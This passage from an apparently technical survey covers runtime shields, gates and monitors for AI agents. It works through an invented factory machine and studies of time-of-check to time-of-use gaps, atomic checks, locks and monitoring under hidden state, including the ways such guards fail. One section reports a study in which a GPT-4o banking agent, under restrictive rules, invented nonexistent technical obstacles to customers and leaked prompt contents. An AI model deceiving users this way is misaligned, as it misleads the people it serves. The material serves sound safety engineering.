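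Alshiekh and colleagues count any behaviour outside the model as a win for the agent, because the shield's guarantee does not cover that case. In their water-tank game, such behaviour leads to a "paradise state" from which the agent can no longer lose. A shield built exactly this way would permit every action from then on, including starting the machine with someone beside it. For a real machine, an engineer should replace the paradise state with an emergency stop and an alarm.

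Blocking every command would be just as bad, since a running machine keeps running until it receives a stop command. The engineer therefore has to choose a specific fallback action in advance. The choice is easy here because stopping is the best option, even when it may be too late. It is harder for a car in heavy traffic, where braking can also cause a collision.

### Systems called shields for language-model agents

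Several guards for language-model agents are also called shields, but not all of them look ahead. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the original method. It uses Claude Opus 5 to translate a written manual, such as a company's travel policy, into temporal-logic rules and a separate set of rules about the arguments of tool calls. A program then turns the temporal rules into a game in which the agent chooses tool calls and the environment chooses their results.

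In one example, the agent must check the distance before booking travel, may not book a flight for a trip under 500 kilometres, and must eventually make a booking. Each state of the game records which requirements still apply. MENTOR blocks calls that break a rule or make a later violation unavoidable, and suggests a call that brings the agent closer to finishing. The suggestion matters because agents often get stuck after a refusal. In 20 runs of a similar task with AgentSpec, the guard blocked a forbidden business-class booking 13 times, and in five of those runs the agent never booked a flight.

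MENTOR models a procedure, not how the physical world changes. In its game, the environment moves only in response to a tool call, so the game cannot represent a person walking towards a machine while the agent is thinking. MENTOR could require a check of the area before "energise", but it would not calculate that a distance of 2 is too close.

It is also unclear how strict the look-ahead is. Anand and colleagues define a call as safe if some complete run that follows the manual still exists after it. Agent-C uses the same test, which is weaker than the one a shield in the original sense applies. This test would permit a start at distance 1, because a safe run exists in which the person stands still. MENTOR's algorithm may apply the stricter test, since it works on a game against the environment, but the definition of a safe call does not require it.

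Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR on 191 tasks from the MANTRA benchmark and 90 from AgentOrca. They ran each task five times and counted it as a success only if all five runs completed it correctly. These are the results for two commercial models on MANTRA:

| Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini alone | with MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | with MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations (47) | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
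| Sneaky Sasquatch (43) | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail (57) | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline (44) | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

On AgentOrca, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B on its own did not succeed in all five runs of any task. With MENTOR, it succeeded in all five runs on 76% of banking tasks and 85% of healthcare tasks.

The improvement is large and appears in every row, but it is far from a guarantee. Some of the remaining failures come from translation and labelling, where a language model turns the task description and free-text tool outputs into facts. The choice of model can greatly affect the result. On the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks, an agent built on Qwen3 succeeded in all three runs 80% of the time with GPT-4.1 as the labeller, but only 7% of the time with the small model Gemma 4. The paper also gives two figures for the same unguarded agent on the operations tasks, 45% and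 28%, so small differences between guards mean little.

MENTOR does not enforce every obligation to the end either. On MANTRA, it lets the agent finish after 25 tool calls even if a required step is missing. This keeps an agent that handles travel from looping forever, but under the same rule, an agent that had to close a valve could leave it open.

### Weighing rules instead of looking ahead

ShieldAgent has a different design. Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, use GPT-4o to extract temporal-logic rules from regulations and company policies, and group the rules by the action they concern. When an agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the relevant rules and uses tools to determine which of their propositions are true. It then compares two possibilities, acting and not acting. Each one's probability is proportional to

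exp(Σ θᵣ · [rule r holds])

where θᵣ is the weight of rule r and the bracket is 1 if the rule holds and 0 if it does not. ShieldAgent permits the action if P(act) − P(do not act) is at least a chosen threshold ε.

In the factory, suppose the rule "energise only if the area is clear" has weight 2, and nobody has reported the area clear. Energising would break the rule, so it has a probability of 12%, against 88% for not energising, and ShieldAgent would normally block the command. If a second rule, "energise after every repair", has weight 3 and the machine has just been repaired, the probability of energising rises to 73%. ShieldAgent could then permit the command although nobody has reported the area clear. Chen and colleagues use weights because some extracted rules are wrong, and treating all of them as absolute would cause many false alarms. But other rules should not be able to outweigh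 a rule that protects a life, so that rule needs an overwhelming weight or a separate gate.

ShieldAgent uses the history of the interaction, but its decision rule contains no model of what the environment could do next. It filters actions against rules and does not compute a winning region. To test it, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark by attacking web agents in six online environments, covering seven categories of risk. The paper gives the benchmark's size as 2,000 examples in one place and 3,000 in another. ShieldAgent identified 90.1% of the violated rules, with a false-positive rate of 4.8%, and needed 58.2% less inference time. These are good results for catching malicious instructions, but they provide no evidence about hazards that develop after an action.

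### An agent with no honest way out

A third approach restricts the agent with a finite-state machine, a diagram of permitted steps. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) studies what can go wrong when no permitted step makes progress. In its experiment, a banking agent built on GPT-4o was given a state machine that blocked what the customer wanted, such as viewing their bill. This machine is a workflow filter, because it lists only which steps may follow which and does not model how the bank's systems or the customer might change.

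A second language model played an increasingly frustrated customer. The researchers also gradually removed the agent's honest responses, for example by forbidding it to step out of its role. In six of eight long sessions under the stricter conditions, the agent invented technical obstacles, such as a delayed hand-off to a "billing module" that did not exist.

The refusals alone did not cause this. In 360 turns with milder restrictions, the state machine rejected 89 steps and the agent invented no obstacles. The agent could still suggest another department or admit to being an AI, although it also revealed information from its prompt. The study tested a single, fairly old model under conditions designed to provoke the behaviour, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. Even so, a shield should always leave the agent a permitted way to report that it cannot proceed and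 to pass the task to a person, since providing one takes little effort.

### Does anyone have a model of the world?

A shield needs a model of the agent's environment, and critics can fairly object that most agents work in places nobody can model. An assistant that reads email, browses the web and edits files faces more situations than an engineer could list. Robots have the same problem, because a shield for a robot that could be placed in any home would need a model that covers any home. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot agents, notes that current demonstrations mostly involve limited tasks, short deployments or controlled environments, and offer no general guarantee of safe operation over long periods.

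Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the "main downside" of their method. They argue that it is unavoidable because, if an action's safety depends on the state of the environment, nobody can tell which actions are safe without knowing something about that environment.

However, the model can leave out almost everything about the environment. In one of their experiments, an agent learned the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine collects divers and has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The agent learned from images of the screen, while the shield used only the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers on board. The shield did not model the enemies or the scoring. With the shield, the agent never broke the two rules about surfacing and performed as well as it had without the shield. The shield read its three inputs directly from the simulator, which a real-world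 shield could not do.

The factory's shield is similarly small. It has 15 states, one for each combination of five distances (0 to 4) and three machine conditions. The agent may use a huge language model to diagnose faults, order parts and write reports, but the game can leave all of that out because the shield only needs to control the power switch.

A shield works when engineers can separate the dangerous part of the environment from the rest and put an upper bound on how fast it changes, such as a person's walking speed or the maximum flow through a valve. The danger of an email that might ruin a reputation depends on what readers know and how they will react, which a small set of states can't capture. A general-purpose agent could still have shields around its few most dangerous tools and weaker checks everywhere else.

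Engineers also have to notice which parts are dangerous. A 15-state model of machine 7 leaves out the conveyor to machine 8, so the shield would still permit a start while someone is clearing a jam on the conveyor.

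## Hazards that appear between the check and the action

In the factory trace, a technician reported the area clear at 210 seconds, and the gate allowed the agent to energise the machine at 215 seconds. Suppose someone steps back inside at 212 seconds. At 215 seconds the report is only five seconds old and no lock is on, so the monitor correctly applies its rule and permits the command, and the machine injures the person inside.

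The rule is satisfied because someone reported the area clear in the last 30 seconds, but a person is inside now.

### A flaw with a long history

Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure. A program checks that something is true and then acts as if it were still true, when it no longer is. Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, trace the idea to two projects on operating-system security from the 1970s. Their main example is a Unix program that runs with full privileges and saves data to a file chosen by an ordinary user:

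1. The program checks that the user may write to the file /tmp/X.
2. The user deletes /tmp/X and gives the same name to a link that leads to the system's password file.
3. The program opens /tmp/X and writes to the password file.

The check gave the right answer about the first file, but the program never checked the second.

Bishop and Dilger say the hazard requires both an interval between the check and the action and someone who can change the relevant facts during that interval. If /tmp/X were in a directory that the user could not alter, the interval would be harmless. The factory can likewise either eliminate the interval or keep people out of the machine while it lasts.

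An attacker makes a failure between the check and the action more likely, but a technician who has forgotten a wrench can also cause one. Agents lengthen this interval, because a language model can take seconds to choose its next action, while two consecutive lines of a program may run microseconds apart. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found the same cause behind several kinds of weakness: a system checks a permission once and then treats it as valid indefinitely. Only two of the papers were mainly about time-of-check to time-of-use failures.

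### How much a shorter gap helps

Suppose people enter the invented machine at random, six times an hour on average. The chance that someone enters during a gap of g seconds is 1 − e^(−g/600), because six entries an hour is one every 600 seconds. The last column assumes one start a day for 250 working days.

| Gap between check and start | Chance of an entry during one gap | Chance of at least one in 250 starts |
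|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 4.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5 s | 0.83% | 88% |
| 0.5 s | 0.083% | 19% |

The factory's rule allows a gap of up to thirty seconds. Shortening the gap to half a second reduces the risk about sixtyfold, but the remaining risk of 19% a year is still far too high for a machine that can kill someone. The true risk could be higher, because people are probably most likely to go back in just after a repair, when they notice they left something behind.

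Sensors also have gaps between readings. A sensor that takes a reading every ten seconds detects a two-second intrusion only one time in five. In the other four cases, *person_inside* never becomes true in the trace, so no formula can detect the intrusion. Reading the sensor at least every two seconds would solve this, as would using a light beam that stays tripped until the monitor reads it.

### Sixty-six office tasks

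Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied this failure in agents that use software tools. They took 66 tasks from an existing benchmark, covering banking, travel, Slack messages and office work. By hand, they labelled 56 of them as vulnerable, meaning that an early step reads something, such as a calendar, and a later step relies on it not having changed. They then tested three defences on an agent built on GPT-4o:

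- Prompt rewriting changes the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. It cut the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- State integrity monitoring uses a finite automaton to stop the agent before it completes a risky pair of tool calls. GPT-4o chose the pairs from the tools' descriptions. The monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% in the agent's plans.
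- Tool fusing combines a risky pair into one tool, so the model does not stop to think between the two calls. On the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three defences, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the gap between the check and the action fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08.

The 12% looks too low, given that 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable. It may count only the runs the automatic monitor flagged, since 14% of 55 is about eight, and eight of 66 is 12%. If so, both percentages leave out most of the vulnerable runs. Either way, the improvement is about three tasks. The shorter gap is the stronger result, though fusing two calls also prevents the model from reacting to what the first returns before the second runs.

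Lilienthal and Hong counted opportunities for failure, because nothing in their test changed the calendar or the files between the check and the action. A later study of web browsing included such changes.

### Web pages that change while the agent thinks

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites. In one case, an agent's task is to buy a plane ticket only if it costs $600 or less. The page shows $500, but the price rises to $700 while the agent is deciding. In another, a subscription pop-up appears where an article link was, so a click meant for the link lands on the pop-up.

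Every agent failed on some type of change, and seven of the ten failed in all 14 cases. The other three identified buttons and links by their place in the page's code rather than by screen position, which protected them when the layout moved. This method did not help when a price changed or a one-time password expired, because the correct button was still the same one. Not all the failures were serious. In two of the real-website cases, an agent failed if it reported a stock or Bitcoin price that was a few seconds old.

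Jiang and colleagues then added a guard to one agent that had failed every case. The guard records changes to the page while the model is planning and cancels the action if it finds any. With the guard, the agent had no failures in ten runs of each case, while a warning in the prompt made no difference. However, many pages change for harmless reasons, such as an advertisement refreshing, and an agent that stops for every change may not finish its task.

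A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between the guard's last check and the click, compared with about ten seconds of planning before. Page changes timed to hit this gap succeeded in two of 1,000 trials with a fixed delay and three of 1,000 with a random one. Although low for misplaced clicks, this rate is high if a click can start dangerous machinery.

### When a gate can guarantee prevention

As part of the work on AgenticRV, the system for connecting monitors to agents, Ferrando sets out exactly what a gate needs to prevent every unsafe effect. Let u be the sequence of effects so far, x the effect the agent now proposes, and L the set of safe sequences. The empty sequence is in L, and so is every beginning of a safe sequence. The gate has to determine whether u followed by x, written ux, is in L. The argument depends on four assumptions, each of which could fail in the factory.

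| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Every effect passes through the gate | Someone starts the machine from a switch on the wall |
| Checks and effects happen one at a time, so the gate tests the sequence that has really occurred | A second agent changes something after the check |
| The gate rejects every effect that would make the sequence unsafe | A vision model mistakes a person for a shadow |
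| A rejection or a monitor failure always stops the action | The monitor times out and the system lets the command through |

The proof is by induction. The empty sequence is safe. If the gate blocks an action, the sequence doesn't change, and if the gate releases one, the longer sequence is also in L. The sequence of effects therefore never becomes unsafe.

The second assumption is the hardest to meet when several agents work at once. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the example of two operations that draw on one team's budget. Both checks show that the team has spent 9 credits, both operations go ahead, and the total reaches 11. Each check was correct for the state it read. To prevent this, the system has to reserve the credits when it checks, or check again before it spends them; recording the events in order is not enough. If a person has to approve the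 spending, the gap between the check and the spending can last for hours.

The argument also fails for the technician's entry at 212 seconds, but for a different reason. Stepping into a machine is not a tool call, so AgenticRV cannot delay her while it finishes a check. The gate would have to control her movements too, for example by keeping a door locked while the agent checks the area and starts the machine.

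Ferrando's argument is about effects, so the gate must keep them separate from attempts. A monitor that counted a blocked request as a violation would keep that verdict and block later commands, even safe ones. Resetting the monitor is risky because it could also erase the record of an approval or its withdrawal. Ferrando proposes a gate that checks only whether the current request is permitted, and a separate audit log that records refused attempts.

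### How long an approval stays valid

A freshness bound limits the time between the check and the action, but conditions can still change during that time. In Ferrando's incident-response example, the agent may apply a destructive fix only if someone approved it at most six steps ago and the agent saved a checkpoint at most three steps ago. Ferrando tested 35 combinations, with approvals one to eight steps old and checkpoints one to five steps old. The gate allowed the fix in exactly the combinations that met both limits.

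The test shows that the monitor counts correctly, but the limits are only illustrative and are measured in steps, not seconds. Each completed tool call adds two steps, one for the attempt and one for the result, and refused attempts also use up steps. If the agent gathers diagnostics and saves a checkpoint after the approval, it attempts the fix at step five, within the limit. If it makes one more call first, the attempt comes at step seven and the gate blocks it.

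For hazards in the physical world, the limit on the delay between check and action should depend on how fast the situation can change. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) measured how quickly correct approvals expire in five simulated systems, including a sensor network and a service that assigns computing jobs. After eight simulator steps, 3.4% to 24.7% of the approved actions were no longer acceptable. Eight steps would take two seconds in a system that updates four times a second.

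Their remedy gives each approval its own lifetime, roughly

lifetime = margin / recent rate of change

where the margin is the distance to the limit that makes the action unacceptable. The method also caps the lifetime, so a quiet period cannot make an approval last forever. With this bound, expired approvals fell to between 0% and 1.8%. A low rate alone could mean that the method rejects nearly everything, so Shraga and colleagues also measured performance on the sensor network. The average score stayed at −960, the same as with no bound, whereas a fixed deadline lowered it to −1,200. They did not test this trade-off on the other four systems.

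The lifetime is an estimate, and sudden movement can make it badly wrong. Suppose the nearest person is 10 metres outside the danger zone and has been moving at about 0.5 metres per second, so the estimated lifetime is 20 seconds. The person then runs towards the machine at 3 metres per second. One second later, the margin is 7 metres. The method gives the latest movement a weight of 10%, so the estimated speed rises only to 0.75 metres per second. The estimated lifetime is then about nine seconds, but the person will reach the danger zone in a little over two.

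Using the greatest possible speed instead of the recent average turns the estimate into a guarantee. If nobody moves faster than 1.4 metres per second, a person 10 metres away cannot arrive within seven seconds. The monitor must count those seconds from when someone looked at the area, not from when it received the report.

Even a recent approval can also lapse when something relevant changes. In *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), each approval covers one execution in one particular state. If someone approves an invoice payment and the company then blocks the vendor, the approval is void. Because each approval works only once, an agent that crashes and retries cannot pay twice.

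### Checking and acting in one operation

Software can sometimes remove the gap altogether. Suppose an agent wants to promote a database snapshot, which it may do only if the snapshot has passed validation. Instead of checking first and writing afterwards, it can send the condition along with the change. In simplified form:

```
UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = true
WHERE id = 12 AND validation = 'passed' AND promoted = false
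```

The database tests the condition and makes the change as one indivisible, or atomic, operation. If validation has failed in the meantime, nothing happens.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared this with other guards on 16 kinds of operation in a real database, PostgreSQL. In their main test, they made another program change the data at the worst moment, just after the check. Some changes made the agent's action unsafe, and others were harmless. These are shares of all 3,520 attempts with each guard:

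| Guard | Unsafe writes | Safe writes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
| Separate check, then write | 45.5% | 0% |
| Write only if the record is unchanged | 0% | 36.4% |
| Write only if the safety condition holds | 0% | 0% |
| Lock the record, check, then write | 0% | 0% |
| Same condition, but with permissions checked in another system | 9.1% | 0% |

A separate check is no better than none if the change comes right after it. When changes came at random times, at most 0.2% of writes made with the check were unsafe, compared with up to 66% of unguarded writes. The guard that blocks an action after any change to the record is safe, but it blocks actions unnecessarily. For example, adding an audit note to a snapshot is enough to block its promotion.

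That guard compares version numbers. When the researchers used the version number that the language model wrote in its request, 4.9% of writes by three small models were unsafe, because a model's wrong number sometimes matched the new version. When the software recorded the number itself, no writes were unsafe.

An atomic operation protects only the facts its condition checks. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that their written conditions did not cover, such as an expired approval or an exhausted quota, and the guard missed all five every time. Adding the missing condition is not always enough. In one case, the agent was supposed to delete a file only if no other job referred to it, and the references were listed in a different table. Even when the delete command included a check of that table, the database deleted the file in all 100 trials in which another job was adding a reference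 at the same moment. The failures stopped only when both programs had to take the same lock first.

Web browsers don't give agents an atomic operation of this kind. Jiang and colleagues propose that browsers let an agent submit a click together with a condition, or briefly freeze the part of the page it is about to use. The nearest equivalent in the factory is a door that cuts the power when it opens, although someone could still be inside when the door is closed.

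### Locking the door before looking

A lock keeps the facts from changing between the check and the action. The technicians' padlocks already protect them from the agent, but nothing stops a technician from walking in once the agent has started. For the invented factory, a lock on the door could do this if the agent follows the right order:

1. Lock the door.
2. Confirm that the area is empty.
3. Energise the machine.
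4. Unlock the door only after the machine has stopped.

If the agent confirmed that the area was empty and then locked the door, someone could enter after the check but before the door locked. If the agent locks the door first, the person at 212 seconds can't get in. The door also needs a release on the inside that cuts the power, in case the check in step 2 misses someone.

If the agent crashes, the door could stay locked indefinitely. Software often avoids this with a lease, a lock that expires after a set time. But a lease can expire while the agent is still working. The machine takes ten seconds to stop, so a 60-second lease on the door is safe only if a separate timer cuts the power by the fiftieth second whenever the agent hasn't renewed the lease.

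Locks work well where there are few entrances and all programs follow the same rules. Nobody can lock a public website or a pavement, so an agent there has to rely on checking just before it acts or on being able to stop.

### Checking again just before the action

A check made just before an action needs new evidence to catch a hazard that has just appeared. The gate in the trace ran at the last moment, at 215 seconds, but it only reread a report that was five seconds old. It would have needed a fresh reading from a sensor in the machine to detect the person inside. Agent-C's database lookups have the same limitation, because the data is only as current as the last update.

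When a task has several steps, the agent should repeat the check before each one. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes a controller for agents that are recovering from a failure. The controller rejects a recovery plan if the relevant state has changed since the plan was approved, then checks the live state again before every operation. Its guarantee holds only if nothing changes between the final check and the operation, and it does not cover arbitrary writes to outside systems.

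An agent may retry an action that a late check has blocked. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models different explanations after a block, in cases where any retry would be unsafe. When the models were told only that the version had changed, and the new reading could itself be out of date, they retried 48% of the time. When they were told which condition had failed and its current value, they retried 1.6% of the time. The gate has to block the retries either way, but a clear message leads to fewer of them, so there are fewer chances for one to get through in the remaining gap between the check and the action.

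### Watching while the machine runs

Even a perfect check before a machine starts can't protect someone who walks in afterward, so the monitor also has to keep checking for people while the machine runs and be able to stop it. The longest delay between a person entering and the machine stopping is the longest possible wait for a sensor reading, plus the time to process the reading, plus the time the machine takes to stop.

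The sensors must detect people far enough away to allow for this. These distances assume a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second and ignore processing time.

| Time between readings | Time to stop | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 10 s | 28 m |
| 0.5 s | 10 s | 14.7 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 1.4 m |
| 0.1 s | 0.5 s | 0.8 m |

Faster readings help at first, but then the main problem becomes how slowly the machine stops. With a brake that stops the machine in half a second, a light beam about a metre from the moving parts would be enough, and people could work nearby without shutting it down.

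Stopping an action partway works only if the action is still doing harm when the monitor detects the problem. It is too late to stop an email that has been sent or a database deletion that has finished, so those actions have to be guarded beforehand with an atomic check, a lock or a backup.

### Shields that receive old readings

A shield can include delay in its model. In the factory game, a person moves at most one step per tick, and the agent may start the machine if nobody is closer than distance 3. If the readings are one tick old, someone who appears to be at distance 3 may already be at distance 2, where a start is unsafe, so the agent must wait until the reading is at least 4. If the machine is already running, the agent must stop it at a reading of 3 instead of 2.

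| Age of the reading | Smallest safe reading for a start | Must stop a running machine at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ticks | 3 | 2 |
| 1 tick | 4 | 3 |
| 2 ticks | 5 | 4 |

With ten-second ticks, a one-tick delay raises the safe starting distance from 42 metres to 56. With one-second ticks, a one-tick delay raises it only from about 17 metres to 18.

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* gives a general method in which the shield receives an old state and records the actions the agent has taken since then. It uses these to work out every state the world could now be in, and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. Solving this directly takes time that grows exponentially with the delay in the worst case. The method therefore solves the problem for a short delay first and discards the states from which safety already can't be guaranteed, since a longer delay cannot make them safe.

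The researchers tested such shields in CARLA, a driving simulator, with delays of up to 1.5 seconds. As the delay grew, the shield made the car brake earlier for other cars and for pedestrians. At a junction with another car, the shield prevented a collision in every situation they tried. Computing the shield for the pedestrian scenario took 0.8 seconds with no delay and 119 seconds with the longest delay.

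In a second test, a robot collected treasures in a small grid while a child chased it. The robot had to avoid colliding with the child.

| Delay | Treasures collected | Times the shield intervened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 step | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 steps | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 steps | 26.8 | 122.0 |

These are averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps. The shield is more conservative when its information is older, so with a three-step delay the robot collects over a third fewer treasures.

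The guarantee holds only if no reading is older than the delay assumed in the model. This is reasonable for a sensor on a dedicated cable, but a language model that labels camera images may take half a second one time and twenty seconds the next. The engineer can set a time limit and have the shield stop the machine whenever a reading arrives too late, so that a slow language model delays production instead of putting someone at risk.

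## Hazards that the monitor cannot see

A check just before an action protects someone only if the sensor can detect them. In the invented factory, a scanner could sweep the machine one second before it starts and still miss a technician kneeling behind a pillar. The workers who started the oven with Jose Melena inside did not know he was there, and they would not have found out by reviewing the same information again.

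A monitor cannot report a fact without evidence, but it can report that the evidence is missing, and sometimes it can infer the fact from other evidence.

### Missing is not the same as false

Ordinary monitors count a proposition as false whenever it is missing from the trace. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, illustrate this with a simulated rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste. One rule allows the rover to return to base for decontamination only if there is gamma radiation. In a sample trace, the rover returns with no gamma reading in the log, so an ordinary monitor reports a violation. But the rover might have been right to return if its radiation sensor had failed.

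Their remedy splits each proposition into two, one for "known to be true" and one for "known to be false", and a failed sensor produces neither. They also group propositions that the monitor cannot tell apart, for example when a blurred image could show either a cut in a barrel or a rust stain.

In his lecture notes, Bollig defines verdicts for such cases using a model of the system. The monitor checks the rule against every execution that the model allows and that fits the observations so far. It reports "true" if the rule holds in all of them, "false" if it fails in all of them, and "unknown" otherwise.

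To compute this, the monitor keeps a belief, which here means the set of states the world could be in. After an observation z, the belief B becomes

B′ = {q′ : some q in B can move to q′ in a step that produces z}

Suppose the factory has no sensor inside the machine, only a badge reader at its single door. The monitor tracks how many people could be inside.

| Event | Possible number inside | "Nobody is inside" |
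|---|---|---|
| Supervisor confirms the area is empty | 0 | true |
| Badge in | 1 | false |
| Reader fails briefly, and at most one person could have passed | 0, 1 or 2 | unknown |
| Badge out | 0 or 1 | unknown |
| Badge out | 0 | true |

Each "badge out" shows that somebody was inside just before it. If a second one never follows the first, the monitor's verdict stays "unknown" until somebody checks whether anyone is inside.

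These inferences depend on the model, in which nobody passes a working reader without a badge. Without a model, an unobserved proposition could be true or false at every step, whatever the monitor observed.

### Whether a hidden error ever shows

Some hidden events leave traces later. Bollig calls a system diagnosable if an observer can always detect a hidden error within a fixed number of steps. He describes four small systems in which an error-free run produces normal readings forever.

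| Readings when the error occurs and afterwards | When the observer can be certain |
|---|---|
| Two normal readings, then a different reading forever | after two steps |
| Normal readings forever | never |
| A blank, then normal readings forever | immediately |
| Normal readings for any finite time, then a different reading forever | eventually, but with no limit on the wait |

The last system is little use to a gate or an emergency stop, because the warning may come long after the injury.

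An engineer can test for this before installing a monitor. Detection within D steps fails exactly when the model contains two executions, only one of which has an error, that produce the same observations up to D steps after the error. For a finite model, a program can search for such a pair in polynomial time. If it finds a pair in which a technician is inside in only one execution, the factory needs another sensor.

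### From possible to probable

Certainty is often too much to ask. Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone is inside the machine before a start. The scanner misses 10% of people and never raises a false alarm. After it reports "clear", Bayes' rule gives

P(inside | clear) = (0.02 × 0.1) / (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98) ≈ 0.20%

A monitor that reports only certainties would still return "unknown" after any number of scans, because the scanner could have missed someone every time. A probability is more informative, but the value of a second scan depends on why the first might have missed someone.

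| "Clear" reports | Each miss is independent | All missed people are behind a pillar | Half of them are behind a pillar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| 2 | 0.020% | 0.20% | 0.11% |
| 3 | 0.002% | 0.20% | 0.10% |

If misses are independent, each scan divides the risk by about ten. If the pillar causes them all, scans after the first don't reduce the risk. In the mixed case, the risk never falls below about 0.10%, however often the scanner runs. The 10% miss rate is the same in all three columns, so an engineer who has measured only that rate can't tell which column applies. With 250 starts a year, a risk of 0.20% per start gives a 40% chance of starting the machine with someone inside at least once in a year, compared with 5% if the risk per start is 0.020%.

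The belief also has to allow for movement. If people enter six times an hour, as in the earlier example, the 0.20% rises to about 5% within 30 seconds of the scan, assuming that nobody who enters leaves again in that time. Forward filtering handles movement and evidence together. Let b(s) be the current probability of state s, P(s, s′) the chance of moving from s to s′, and O(z | s′) the chance of observing z in s′. The new belief is proportional to

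O(z | s′) · Σₛ b(s) · P(s, s′)

The sum predicts where everyone could be now, and the factor in front of it adjusts the prediction for the new reading. The monitor keeps a probability for each possible state because the true state is hidden, whereas the current state is always known in the chains that ProbGuard learns.

### When the environment also makes choices

Forward filtering needs a probability for every movement, but these probabilities are often unknown. In *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021) describe a plane coming in to land while a maintenance vehicle waits beside the runway. The engineers may know how often the plane's camera misjudges the vehicle's position, but not how likely the driver is to cross. A cautious monitor therefore has to consider every choice the driver could make and report the highest resulting risk.

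Each pattern of choices gives a different probability distribution, and the number of patterns can grow exponentially. Suppose a technician is equally likely to be at any of n workbenches, and at each one she may stand or crouch, with unknown probability. Choosing one posture for each bench gives 2ⁿ possible patterns. Junges and colleagues construct a model with this structure that has only 2n + 1 states. With n = 30, it has 61 states and more than a billion distributions to track.

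The monitor can reduce the number of distributions it keeps by treating each one as a point in space. Together, the points span a shape called the convex hull. The overall risk is a weighted average of the risks in the individual states, so it is always highest at a corner of the hull, and the monitor can discard every point that is not a corner. In the workbench example, however, all 2ⁿ points are corners, so the monitor cannot discard any.

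Dropping small probabilities is also unsafe. In one of the paper's examples, the monitor rounds a probability of 1/4 down to zero, which makes the next observation appear impossible. After such a step, the error in the risk estimate can be arbitrarily large.

Unrolling avoids exponential growth. It makes one copy of the model for each observation so far and sends every path that contradicts an observation back to the start. A standard algorithm then finds the choices that lead to the highest risk. This takes time polynomial in the size of the model and the length of the trace, but memory use grows with every observation.

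Junges and colleagues tested these methods on 50 random traces per model, with a limit of one second for each risk estimate. The table shows how many traces each method could follow for 500 observations.

| Model | States | Plain filtering | Filtering with convex hull | Unrolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing plane | 20,910 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Landing plane, sensor with changing quality | 20,232 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
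| Robot with a limited battery | 45,073 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Robot avoiding another with a hidden direction | 377,101 | 2 | 50 | 45 |
| Robot avoiding another that is often out of view | 2,161 | 0 | 1 | 49 |

Using the convex hull makes a large difference in practice despite the worst case, but the method still followed only one trace on the smallest model, because a robot that is out of view could be in any of many places. A small room full of obstacles may therefore be harder to monitor than a large factory with one blind corner.

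### When the probabilities are uncertain

The 2% in the scanner example has to be estimated. If the factory has few records, the true figure might lie anywhere between 0.5% and 7%. At 7%, the risk after one "clear" report is 0.75%, nearly four times the earlier estimate.

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) builds this uncertainty into the model by giving each transition an interval of probabilities instead of a single value. The monitor reports the highest risk that any combination of values within the intervals allows. If the true model lies within the intervals, this estimate is never lower than that of an ideal monitor with the same observations.

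The intervals start out almost as wide as possible and narrow as recordings accumulate, quickly for common situations and slowly for rare ones. The learning program therefore calculates the highest and lowest risk for a set of test traces and collects more recordings wherever the two are far apart. The recordings have to include the states that will later be hidden, so in practice they come from a simulator or a period with extra sensors.

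In a test with two robots, a monitor that used a single estimate for each probability underestimated the risk on almost half the traces, while the interval monitor almost always overestimated it. In another test, designed around rare situations, the single-estimate monitor rated some high-risk traces as low-risk because it had learned from so few examples. The interval monitor was slower, taking 20 milliseconds per estimate on one model instead of 1.8.

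The method has trouble with large models, and on the two largest, every monitor's estimates were far from the ideal ones. The guarantee does not hold when the model omits a relevant variable. When Skurka and colleagues withheld some of the variables in a simplified game of snakes and ladders, the interval monitor underestimated the risk on a significant number of traces.

### Shields for a set of possible states

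An ordinary winning region is the set of states from which safety is still possible. When the state is hidden, the region has to contain beliefs, which are sets of possible states, because a set can be unsafe even if each state in it would be safe if it were known.

Suppose a factory boiler must release steam through its left or right duct within a minute, and a technician is cleaning one of them. The agent can safely use the other duct if it knows which one she is cleaning. If nobody knows, neither choice is safe. If the agent has time to switch on a camera that shows both ducts, it can still release the steam safely, and the shield permits the release only after the camera has shown where she is.

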